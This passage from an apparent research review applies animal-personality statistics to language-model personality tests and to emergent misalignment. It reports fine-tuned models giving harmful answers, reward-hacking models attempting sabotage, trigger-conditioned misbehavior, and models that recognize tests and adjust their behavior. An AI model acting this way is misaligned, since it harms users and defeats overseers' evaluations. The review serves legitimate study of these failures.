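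Some of this gap may come from the scales. A model that gives the middle answer to every item on a five-point questionnaire scores 50. If it then picks the cautious option in every scenario, it scores 0 on the scenarios. The two scores differ by 50 points even though none of its questionnaire answers described it as reckless.

### Response bias in questionnaires

A model can also answer consistently because of a test's format. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, separate the trait a test is meant to measure from response bias, a tendency to choose one end of a scale, one label or one position whatever the item says. They write respondent i's answer to item j as:

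xᵢⱼ = m + kⱼ(θᵢ − m) + bᵢ + εᵢⱼ

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θᵢ is the respondent's trait level, bᵢ is the respondent's response bias, and εᵢⱼ is noise. The keying kⱼ is +1 for a forward-keyed item, where agreement indicates more of the trait, and −1 for a reverse-keyed item, where agreement indicates less.

Consider four invented respondents who answer two neuroticism items on a scale from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree), without noise:

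| Trait | Bias | "I worry about things" (forward) | "I keep my cool" (reverse) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | +1 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | −1 | 2 | 2 |

A questionnaire with only forward-keyed items would give the anxious respondent in the first row the same score as the agreeing respondent in the third.

The test for bias uses both forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. Apart from noise, a respondent with trait level θ and bias b gives an average answer of θ + b on forward-keyed items and 2m − θ + b on reverse-keyed ones, where m is the midpoint of the scale. Across respondents, the covariance of these two averages is the variance of b minus the variance of θ, so the averages correlate negatively if respondents differ mainly in the trait and positively if they differ mainly in bias. If there are enough items to make noise negligible, the share of the differences due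 to bias is (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is the correlation between the two averages.

Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item Big Five questionnaire to 56 models and compared the results with answers from 20,993 people. In people, the correlation ρ ranged from −0.82 for neuroticism to −0.69 for agreeableness, so bias accounted for 9–16% of the differences. In models, it ranged from +0.61 for agreeableness to +0.81 for extraversion, so bias accounted for 81–90%. Five models gave the same answer to every item, but when they were excluded, the correlations for the remaining models were still between 0.55 and 0.74.

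The 81–90% attributed to bias is a share of the differences among models. If training made every model equally agreeable, the trait variance would be zero, and bias would account for all the differences, even if the bias were small. A large share for bias therefore doesn't rule out dispositions that models have in common.

Most of the models in the sample were also fairly small. Of the 56, 46 had openly available weights, and at least half of those would run on a single good graphics card.

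The median size was about 7.5 billion weights. The ten proprietary models, which included versions of Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini, were less biased. Their bias was about the same as a typical person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and about twice as large on openness and extraversion. Ten models are too few to estimate the share of bias among proprietary models separately.

A model's response bias tended to keep its direction and size within a questionnaire and across instruments of the same type, but less so between self-reports and tasks. Response bias can therefore be highly repeatable, and it would count as personality if personality means any lasting difference in recorded behavior. It still isn't the trait the questionnaire names, just as a hermit crab's slow recovery isn't shyness if the crab simply moves slowly.

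### Response bias in choice tasks

Behavioral tests can have the same problem. If a model repeatedly chooses between a safe gamble and a risky one that is always option B, a bias toward the letter B will make the model look reliably risk-seeking. If the risky gamble is option B in only half the problems, the same bias raises the model's risk score in that half and lowers it in the other.

Meyer and colleagues looked for this effect in 29 instruments, each a scale or task that measures one trait. Five came from the Big Five questionnaire and 24 from a set of self-reports and choice tasks about risk. They recoded the answers so that a high score always meant more of the trait, then calculated how strongly each instrument's items correlated with one another across models.

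On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the average correlation between items was 0.61, which psychologists would normally take as evidence of a coherent trait. On balanced instruments, where about half the items are reverse-keyed, the average correlation was close to zero. Across the 29 instruments, the share of reverse-keyed items correlated with this measure of consistency at −0.95 in models and −0.41 in people.

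The equation predicts such a fall if bias dominates. After recoding, a bias toward agreement raises scores on forward-keyed items and lowers them on reverse-keyed ones. With five items of each kind, the 20 pairs with the same keying correlate positively and the 25 with opposite keying correlate negatively, so the average correlation is slightly below zero. A trait would make all 45 pairs correlate positively, so an average near zero suggests the models differ little in the trait the instrument is meant to measure.

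The behavioral tasks followed the same pattern as the self-reports, but the main analysis included only three of them. In one, the position of the risky option depended on whether the gamble involved gains or losses. People often avoid risky gambles over gains but accept them over losses. A model that did the same would choose the same position throughout and appear to have a response bias. The evidence on behavioral tasks is therefore weaker than the evidence on questionnaires. Researchers can easily avoid the problem by putting the risky option in each position equally often for both gains and losses.

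### Behavior in four kinds of interaction

Liu and colleagues tested behavior in more varied settings. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 3,200 scenarios, each with two reasonable options, covering 20 behaviors such as organization, financial risk-taking, yielding to pressure and sincerity. The scenarios belong to four kinds of interaction, which serve as contexts. The examples below all test organization:

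- First-person choice: the model has thirty jumbled spice jars and either leaves them or arranges them alphabetically.
- Everyday advice: the model advises a user to shop for groceries with or without a list.
- Task advice: the model recommends how a cook should manage more than 200 saved recipes.
- Task execution: the model turns raw notes from a meeting into a document, either keeping their order or sorting them into sections.

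A model's profile is a set of 20 percentages, one for each behavior, each showing how often the model chose the option that counts toward that behavior. Each behavior had 40 scenarios in each kind of interaction. When Liu and colleagues split these at random into halves of 20, the two profiles of the same model correlated at 0.93 on average.

Profiles from different kinds of interaction correlated at 0.76 on average, ranging from 0.37 to 0.97. Profiles from the two kinds of advice were the most similar (0.89), while those from first-person choices and task execution were less similar (0.63). Noise explains little of the drop from 0.93 to 0.76, because full profiles of 40 scenarios per behavior are even more reliable than the halves.

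Noise matters more for single behaviors. Across four kinds of interaction, a model's highest and lowest rates for one behavior differed by an average of 23.4 percentage points. But if the model's true rate were 21% in all four, the highest and lowest rates measured from 40 scenarios each would still differ by about 13 points on average.

The models also included two copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one fine-tuned on good medical data and the other on bad. Liu and colleagues included them because fine-tuning on bad medical advice can cause emergent misalignment, and comparing the two profiles could show whether such fine-tuning also changes everyday behavior. They don't discuss how the profiles differed.

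### Why a profile correlation is not repeatability

A profile correlation can be high even when repeatability (R) is zero, because it compares different behaviors within one model, while R depends on how much models differ on a single behavior. If every model chose the risky gamble in 10% of scenarios, flattered the user in 40% and tidied up in 70% every time it was tested, each model's profile would correlate perfectly between tests. But the among-model variance would be zero for all three behaviors, so R would be zero.

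We can relate the two measures by dividing the variance in a set of profiles into three parts. S is the variance among behaviors in the profile that all models share, A is the variance due to each model's lasting departures from that shared profile, and E is the remaining variance. If these parts are independent, the expected profile correlation is (S + A) / (S + A + E), and R for a typical behavior is A / (A + E).

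| S | A | E | Profile correlation | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 93 | 0 | 7 | 0.93 | 0 |
| 90 | 3 | 7 | 0.93 | 0.30 |
| 50 | 43 | 7 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| 0 | 93 | 7 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

A split-half correlation of 0.93 is therefore compatible with almost any R. When the summer camp researchers measured children's if–then signatures, they avoided this problem by first comparing each child's behavior with the average for all children in the same situation, which removes S.

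The design of the scenarios makes a large S likely. In every scenario, option A is the riskier or less controlled choice and option B is the more cautious one. A high score means choosing B for seven of the behaviors, such as organization and sincerity, and A for the other 13, such as financial risk-taking. The seven models for which Liu and colleagues report choice rates chose A about 21% of the time on average.

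A model that chose A at random 21% of the time, whatever the scenario, would score about 79 on seven behaviors and about 21 on the other 13, and its expected split-half correlation would be about 0.90. A preference for the letter B, or a real preference for caution shared by all the models, could therefore produce nearly all of the reported stability. Neither can fully explain the results, because a constant preference would also produce a correlation of about 0.95 between kinds of interaction, well above the 0.76 observed.

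The published figures don't allow an estimate of R. The most relevant figure is each model's overall rate of choosing A, which ranged from 16.8% for Qwen2.5-14B to 26.3% for Llama-3.1-8B, with a standard deviation of about 3 points. If each rate comes from all 3,200 scenarios, sampling error is below 1 point, so the models probably differ. But these rates combine all the behaviors and all four kinds of interaction, and the differences may partly reflect different biases toward a letter. Estimating R would require each model's rate for each behavior in each kind of interaction, preferably with the labels swapped in half the scenarios.

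*Machine individuality* separates shared differences from individual ones, though only for word ratings. Ten models rated more than 100,000 words five times on each of 14 scales, such as how exciting or how masculine a word is. On average, 32.1% of the variance came from differences among words that the models agreed about, and 16.9% came from individual models rating particular words differently from the others. The remaining 51% combined noise with each model's tendency to rate all words high or low. For ratings of a given word, repeatability (R) is therefore at least 16.9 / (16.9 + 51), or about 0.25.

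A model's departures on 13 scales also explained 1.7 to 3.4 times as much of the variance in its departures on the remaining scale as other models' departures did. This suggests some consistency across scales, but response bias could still contribute. The analysis removes a tendency to rate everything high or low, but not a tendency to use both ends of the scale, which alone would make a model depart from the others on thousands of words.

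### Changing the situation or the model

Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested in *PTCBench* whether a described situation changes a model's self-reported personality. They gave a Big Five questionnaire to four models and two agent systems, which are programs that let a model work through a task in several steps. They then gave the questionnaire again after telling each model or agent system that it was in a certain place, such as a bar or a workplace, or going through a life event, such as marriage or unemployment. When the event was divorce, GPT-4o-mini's extraversion score fell by 10.3 points and its neuroticism score rose by 11.6, on scales with a maximum of 60.

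The prompt included the systems' earlier scores and an instruction to immerse themselves in the situation, so the changes may mainly show that a model can answer as a divorced person would. The changes are also in self-reports, which don't show that the model would behave differently.

One of the agent systems, AutoGen, ran on GPT-4o-mini. Its conscientiousness score fell by nearly 20 points in several of the places, while GPT-4o-mini's score typically fell by about 2 when the model ran alone. The same weights can therefore respond very differently inside another program, which matters for deciding what counts as the individual.

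Yu and colleagues also report intraclass correlations for single tests, which ranged from 0.67 to 0.96 without a described situation and from 0.64 to 0.91 with one. Each figure describes how well one system reproduces its own answers, so all of them could be high even if the systems were identical. They are therefore not the repeatability (R) of a population of models, although R is also an intraclass correlation. The researchers repeated any set of runs whose combined reliability was 0.8 or lower, which removed the least consistent results.

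Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, altered the model instead of the situation. They studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a fairly small model, and looked for features in its internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) that differed between descriptions of behavior high and low in a trait. For each Big Five trait, they then shifted the activations in either direction along one feature while the model advised users in varied situations.

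| Trait | Share of high-trait choices, unaltered | Pushed up | Pushed down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 45% | 66% | 40% |
| Neuroticism | 21% | 44% | 10% |
| Openness | 52% | 54% | 52% |

The same changes affected the model's performance on separate tests of social skills. For instance, raising agreeableness instead of lowering it improved anger management but worsened performance on several tasks that require acting independently. An internal feature can therefore influence behavior in more than one context, much as hormones do in lizards. But the experiment altered only one model, so it doesn't show that models ordinarily differ in these features.

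Zhang and colleagues also told the model to adopt a personality. This changed the share of extraverted choices to 57% or 21%, depending on the instruction, but asking for more neuroticism raised neurotic choices only from 21% to 22%. Persona prompts can thus affect choices as well as self-reports, at least for some traits and tasks, which qualifies Han and colleagues' finding on sycophancy.

### Pooled rates and suspicion of being tested

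A single rate pooled over many scenarios can also hide how consistent a model is. Suppose researchers test three models in 25 scenarios where they could cheat, with the same number of runs per scenario. Model A cheats in 4% of all its runs, model B in 8% and model C in 63%.

These rates don't show how the cheating is distributed across scenarios. The 8% could mean that model B cheats occasionally in all 25 scenarios, or that it always cheats in two and never in the others. If it always cheats in two, the pooled rate would be a poor guide for anyone whose task resembles either of them.

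Pooled rates also don't show whether models keep the same ranking from one scenario to the next. Model C must have cheated in at least 16 scenarios to reach 63%, so its difference from model A can't come from one or two unusual tests. But models A and B differ by only 4 points, which could come from a single scenario in which B always cheats and A never does. To estimate consistency across contexts, researchers need each model's rate in each scenario.

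Even those rates would describe only how models behave during tests. Liu and colleagues cite evidence that the most advanced models can recognize an evaluation and adjust their answers. They raise this as an objection to questionnaires, but it also applies to behavioral tests. If a model behaves differently when a test seems likely, then how likely a test seems is part of its environment, and researchers are observing only one end of its reaction norm. As with the four invented fish, the models' ranking at that end may not predict their ranking at the other.

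A model that recognizes a test won't necessarily behave differently in it. Researchers could compare runs in which a model mentions that it may be under test with runs in which it doesn't, but the two sets may differ in other ways, such as how realistic the scenarios are. Comparing the same models' behavior in tests and in ordinary use would be a better check. Fisher and colleagues made a similar comparison with crickets and found that shyness in the laboratory did not predict shyness in the wild.

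## Broad misbehavior after narrow fine-tuning, tested as a syndrome

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it behave badly on subjects outside those examples. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It resembles a behavioral syndrome because misbehavior in one context comes with misbehavior in others. But a syndrome is a correlation, across individuals, between behaviors in different contexts, and most experiments on emergent misalignment compare only the average behavior of models trained on the bad examples with that of models that weren't.

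### Harmful answers after training on insecure code

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a request for code with insecure code and doesn't mention the security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, recount that it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and advocated eradicating humanity.

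On eight open-ended questions that Betley's team selected, about 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned. The original GPT-4o and copies fine-tuned on secure code gave almost no such answers. Copies also stayed harmless when they were fine-tuned on the same insecure code but the user had asked for it, for example for a computer security class. Learning to write flawed code therefore does not by itself cause the broad misbehavior. The assistant's apparent intentions in the examples seem to matter.

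In the usual test, a language model grades each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. Researchers count an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The coherence cutoff excludes garbled answers.

Turner and colleagues (2025) produced the effect by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), they found it in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, and could cause it with a single rank-1 adapter, a small add-on that changes a layer's output along only one direction. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), three models trained on medical, financial and sports data each answered 168 prompts on other subjects eight times. Their answers were misaligned 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time, respectively.

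The effect also occurs in reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found that models that learned to cheat on programming tasks (reward hacking) also attempted sabotage and cooperated with malicious users, although nobody had trained them to do either.

Researchers disagree about why narrow training has such broad effects. Wang and colleagues (2025) attribute them to a misaligned persona that fine-tuning strengthens, and they found directions in a model's internal activations that control this persona. Chen and colleagues (2025) identified similar directions, which they call persona vectors, for traits such as malice and sycophancy. How far fine-tuning moved a model along one of these vectors predicted how strongly it showed the trait afterward. Other researchers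 emphasize the intent that the training data implies, or properties of the training process.

### Models with the same rate and different profiles

Domingues and colleagues built EMERGE, a benchmark that measures eight behaviors separately, because a single misalignment rate does not show which behaviors changed. The eight are abusive content, hostility to humanity, help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, hallucination and sycophancy. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets and tested them on 3,202 items. They left out any item on the same subject as the training data, such as requests for malware when the model had trained on insecure code. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control copies on the same prompts with good answers, and these showed almost no increase in misalignment.

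Models with the same rate on Betley's eight questions could have very different profiles across the eight behaviors. Wang and colleagues had noticed a similar pattern, in which models trained on insecure code tended to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on incorrect advice tended to recommend harmful actions.

These results are evidence against a single tendency that raises every kind of misbehavior in proportion, but they are compatible with a syndrome. If two behaviors correlate at 0.6 across models, models that match exactly on one behavior still have 64% of the variance in the other.

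Scores for some behaviors could also rise together because of how EMERGE calculates them. For four of the eight behaviors, including abusive and dangerous content, a refusal counts as good behavior. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10% of the requests it doesn't refuse. If it refuses 80% of requests, its misalignment rate is 2%, and if it refuses 20%, the rate is 8%. A general drop in refusals would therefore raise all four scores. Domingues and colleagues also report refusals, coherence and general ability, so readers can check for this effect and for damage from the fine-tuning.

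EMERGE includes only one training run for each combination of model and dataset. If a Llama model trained on medical advice scores worse on two behaviors than a Qwen model trained on financial advice, the cause could be the starting model, the dataset, their combination or chance events in either run.

### Why a shift in means is not a syndrome

Suppose we treat each fine-tuned copy, meaning one set of weights from one training run, as an individual. A syndrome would then mean that copies that give more harmful answers than others in one context also tend to give more in another.

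Comparing treated and control copies does not test for a syndrome. Suppose ten control copies never give harmful answers, while ten treated copies give them in an average of 20% of conversations about money and 30% of conversations about politics. Among the treated copies, the rates have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points in each context and are uncorrelated between contexts. Across all 20 copies, the rates still correlate at about 0.92, because the treated copies have higher average rates than the controls in both contexts.

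The correlation of 0.92 correctly describes those 20 copies, but it comes entirely from the researcher training half of them on bad examples. A difference between male and female sticklebacks can create a correlation in a mixed sample in the same way. The two copies of Llama that Liu and colleagues trained on good and bad medical data could likewise show only a shift.

If all the treated copies misbehaved at the same rates, there would be no differences between them to correlate, and so no syndrome, however harmful they were. For a developer deciding whether to fine-tune on certain data, the change in the average rate of misbehavior may matter more than any correlation.

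### Copies that differ only by chance

Few studies train many copies of a model the same way and compare them. *From Optimal Policies to Individual Differences* (2026) criticizes reinforcement learning researchers for usually reporting only the average or best run, which hides the range of behaviors that training can produce.

*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026), a small project, is an exception. It trained Qwen3.5-2B, a small model, 60 times by reinforcement learning on questions mostly about the model itself. After each answer, the model chose its own reward from 0 to 9 without being given any criteria. Half the runs used one wording of the request for a reward, and half used another. Apart from this wording, all the runs used the same starting weights and the same prompts in the same order.

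The copies still ended up very different. Some claimed humanlike feelings, one took on the identity of "the Guardian Angel of China", and others produced strings of hyphenated nonsense. Zhong found that most copies gave consistent answers to different questions.

These runs resemble the clonal Amazon mollies. Feedback is a plausible cause of the differences, since each update changed both the model's answers and how it rated later ones. But Zhong calls the work a toy project, and response bias complicates the results because many copies answered "yes" to almost any question. The questions were also about what the models claim about themselves, so the project does not show whether copies differ in harmful behavior.

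Ordinary fine-tuning has no such feedback, because every copy learns from the same fixed answers, so copies may differ much less. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning schedule for one narrow dataset, looking for runs that learned the task equally well but misbehaved less on other subjects. They found no strong examples. This hints that copies differ little, but repeating one schedule many times would be a more direct test.

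The same team found that misalignment varies across test questions. The original model's activations on a question partly predicted how aligned the answer would be after fine-tuning. So part of the pattern seems to exist before fine-tuning, and all copies of that model would share it. Similar patterns in two copies are therefore poor evidence that they share an individual tendency.

### An experiment that could find a syndrome

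Researchers could test for a syndrome by fine-tuning 40 copies of one model on the same bad examples, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the order of the examples and other chance details of training. They would train another 40 copies on good answers to the same prompts. They would test each copy in several contexts, such as advice, politics and programming, with perhaps 100 questions per context and ten answers per question.

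A suitable model uses log-odds, the logarithm of a rate divided by one minus that rate, because the scatter of a percentage depends on its size. The log-odds that copy i gives a harmful answer to question j in context k are:

Lᵢₖⱼ = μₖ + αᵢₖ + qₖⱼ + vᵢₖⱼ

| Term | What its variance measures |
|---|---|
| αᵢₖ | Lasting differences among copies in context k |
| qₖⱼ | Differences among questions that affect all copies |
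| vᵢₖⱼ | Particular copies' departures on particular questions |

The average for the context is μₖ, and randomly sampling each answer adds further variance. A syndrome is a nonzero correlation between the copies' α values in two contexts, so the experiment must first show that α varies between copies. If the control copies show the same correlation, it comes from fine-tuning in general and not from the bad examples.

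One of the main difficulties in animal research is that a temporary state, like a fish's hunger, can carry over from one measurement to the next. This experiment would avoid that if every answer came from a new conversation with the same weights and settings. No temporary state would carry over between answers, so the within-individual correlation would be zero by design.

A single answer is nevertheless a very poor guide to a copy's long-run rate of misalignment. For the three models with rates of 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3%, scoring each answer as 1 (misaligned) or 0 gives a variance of about 0.21 within a model and, after subtracting sampling error, only about 0.0017 among the models. Repeatability (R) is therefore about 0.008, and even this includes the effect of the models' different training data. A phenotypic correlation based on one answer per context would be close to zero even if the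 copies' long-run rates were perfectly correlated.

Averaging many answers solves this problem. With an R of 0.008 and 1,344 independent answers per model, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of about 0.92. Answers are easy to generate, so the main limit on precision is the number of copies. With 40 copies, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.43. They would need about 85 copies to have the same chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3.

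Using several datasets would let researchers split each α into a part shared by copies trained on the same data and a part specific to each copy, much as biologists separate differences between nests from differences between nestlings in the same nest. Datasets that cause more harm in one context might also cause more in another, even if harm in the two contexts is uncorrelated among copies trained on the same data. That result would help a developer choose training data, but not choose among copies trained on the same data.

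### Whether the behaviors can be uncoupled

Training a language model to behave badly in one context but still behave well in others is the equivalent of selecting against a correlation in animals.

Soligo and colleagues (2026) did roughly this, as summarized in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*. During fine-tuning, they penalized the model for changing its answers on other subjects, using KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. With this penalty, a model could learn the narrow bad behavior without the broad misbehavior, though the broad solution was easier to learn and more stable. The two can therefore be separated, but training tends to produce them together unless something opposes it. Similarly, a genetic correlation can slow evolution without preventing it.

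MacDiarmid and colleagues gave their reward-hacking models ordinary safety training with chat-like prompts. The models then behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved when they worked as agents, so the link between behavior in the two contexts was not permanent. A developer who tested only chat behavior would have thought the problem was solved.

Inoculation prompting is meant to prevent the broad effect during training. Researchers add an instruction that requests the bad behavior, so that the model is less likely to learn it as a default. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes models trained on insecure code with a system prompt that called the assistant malicious and evil. These models showed no emergent misalignment when tested without a system prompt or with one that asked for helpful, honest and harmless behavior.

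But the tendency had not disappeared. The system prompt "You are evil" easily brought it out, and "You write insecure code" did so to some degree. Even a prompt about writing secure code had an effect. Inoculation changed the models' reaction norm, which is how their behavior varies with the prompt, and researchers who test only with ordinary prompts observe just one end of it.

Betley and colleagues produced a similar pattern by training models on examples that contained insecure code when a trigger phrase was present and secure code when it was absent. The models gave harmful answers to unrelated questions when the trigger was present, but almost never without it. Domingues and colleagues cite later work by Dubiński and others in which some attempts to prevent emergent misalignment also produced models that pass standard tests but misbehave when the prompt contains certain cues.

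These conditional models show that the behaviors can be uncoupled only if the narrow behavior continues where the broad one has stopped. If an inoculated model still writes insecure code under an ordinary prompt but gives harmless advice, the two have been uncoupled. If it does both only under an "evil" prompt, they still occur together, and the training has changed only when they occur.

Some of the coupling may also depend on incidental features of the data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to erase the misbehavior almost immediately, and that models could be misaligned and realigned repeatedly. The results were highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training examples, which counts against a deep and permanent link. A syndrome found with one dataset therefore might not appear with a slightly different version of the same advice.

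### Selection during training

Ordinary fine-tuning has no close equivalent of the selection in the adaptive hypothesis, because it trains the model to reproduce example answers and never scores its behavior on other subjects. Reinforcement learning is more like selection, and Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe it with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next:

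ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E(ω × Δs)

T is the average trait score of the model's outputs, s is the score of one output, and ω is that output's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The last term is zero if an output's score never changes, as when a reply counts as flattering whichever version of the model wrote it. The average then changes only through the covariance between s and ω.

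Suppose training rewards correct answers and ignores whether they agree with the user:

| Output | Share before | ω | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and agrees with the user | 30% | 1.2 | 36% |
| Correct and disagrees | 20% | 1.2 | 24% |
| Wrong and agrees | 10% | 0.8 | 8% |
| Wrong and disagrees | 40% | 0.8 | 32% |

Agreement is not rewarded directly, but it rises from 40% to 44% because agreeing answers are more often correct. Soubki and colleagues call this effect trait hitchhiking and propose it as a mechanism for emergent misalignment. They tested the equation by training a small Qwen model on arithmetic problems with suggested answers of varying accuracy, rewarding only correctness. Their estimates closely matched the measured changes in how much wrong suggestions influenced the model.

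A close match is limited evidence, because the equation is true by definition and ω can be calculated only after the update. The equation explains how a trait can spread when it is associated with reward, but not why training on code should change answers about politics. Explaining that requires knowing how training on one subject affects another through the model's shared weights. Shared weights are more like a single gene that affects several traits (pleiotropy) than separate genes that happen to occur together.

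*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 2026), by Teun van der Weij and six co-authors, presents a related framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The paper predicts that more varied training with the same total computation favors strategies that work across many environments, such as reasoning about how to obtain reward.

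An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, helps explain why. In each training environment, the model can use either a local trick or a general reward-seeking strategy. Suppose training lasts 1,000 steps, split evenly among the environments, and practicing the general strategy in one environment helps half as much in every other. With one environment, either approach gets 1,000 steps of practice if the model uses it throughout. With ten, a local trick gets only 100 steps, while the general strategy gets 100 plus half of the other 900, or 550. The general strategy can therefore displace the local tricks even if the model rarely uses it at first, provided that it starts with some advantage in skill or improves quickly.

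The post acknowledges that several of its assumptions are unrealistic. It assumes, for example, that getting better at a task without thinking about reward doesn't help the model do that task when it does think about reward. The evidence from trained models is mixed. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that later versions of OpenAI's o3 from a single reinforcement-learning run sided more with what they believed their grader wanted. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the result in the open model Olmo 3 and found no such effect.

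If a general strategy takes over, it should produce similar behavior in many contexts, but this is again a change in the average. A syndrome would require some copies to adopt the strategy more than others. That seems most likely when the general strategy and the local tricks are closely matched, so that chance events early in training determine which one a copy adopts. With much more varied training, every copy might adopt the general strategy, and the correlation among copies would disappear because they would no longer differ.

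The comparison with natural selection also has a basic limit, because training selects among a single model's outputs, whereas natural selection acts on individuals that survive and reproduce. Trout can create a correlation among sticklebacks by eating certain fish, but updating one copy of a model removes no other copies. Developers come closer to this kind of selection when they train several copies and keep the ones that pass a safety test. If rates of misbehavior are roughly normally distributed and a developer discards the half of the copies that do worse on a chat test, the remaining copies' average misbehavior on that test is about 0.8 standard deviations lower than the original average. If chat and agent behavior correlate at 0.6 among copies, average misbehavior in agent tasks also falls, by about 0.48 standard deviations. If the correlation is zero, it doesn't fall, even if the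 bad training data made every copy worse in both contexts.
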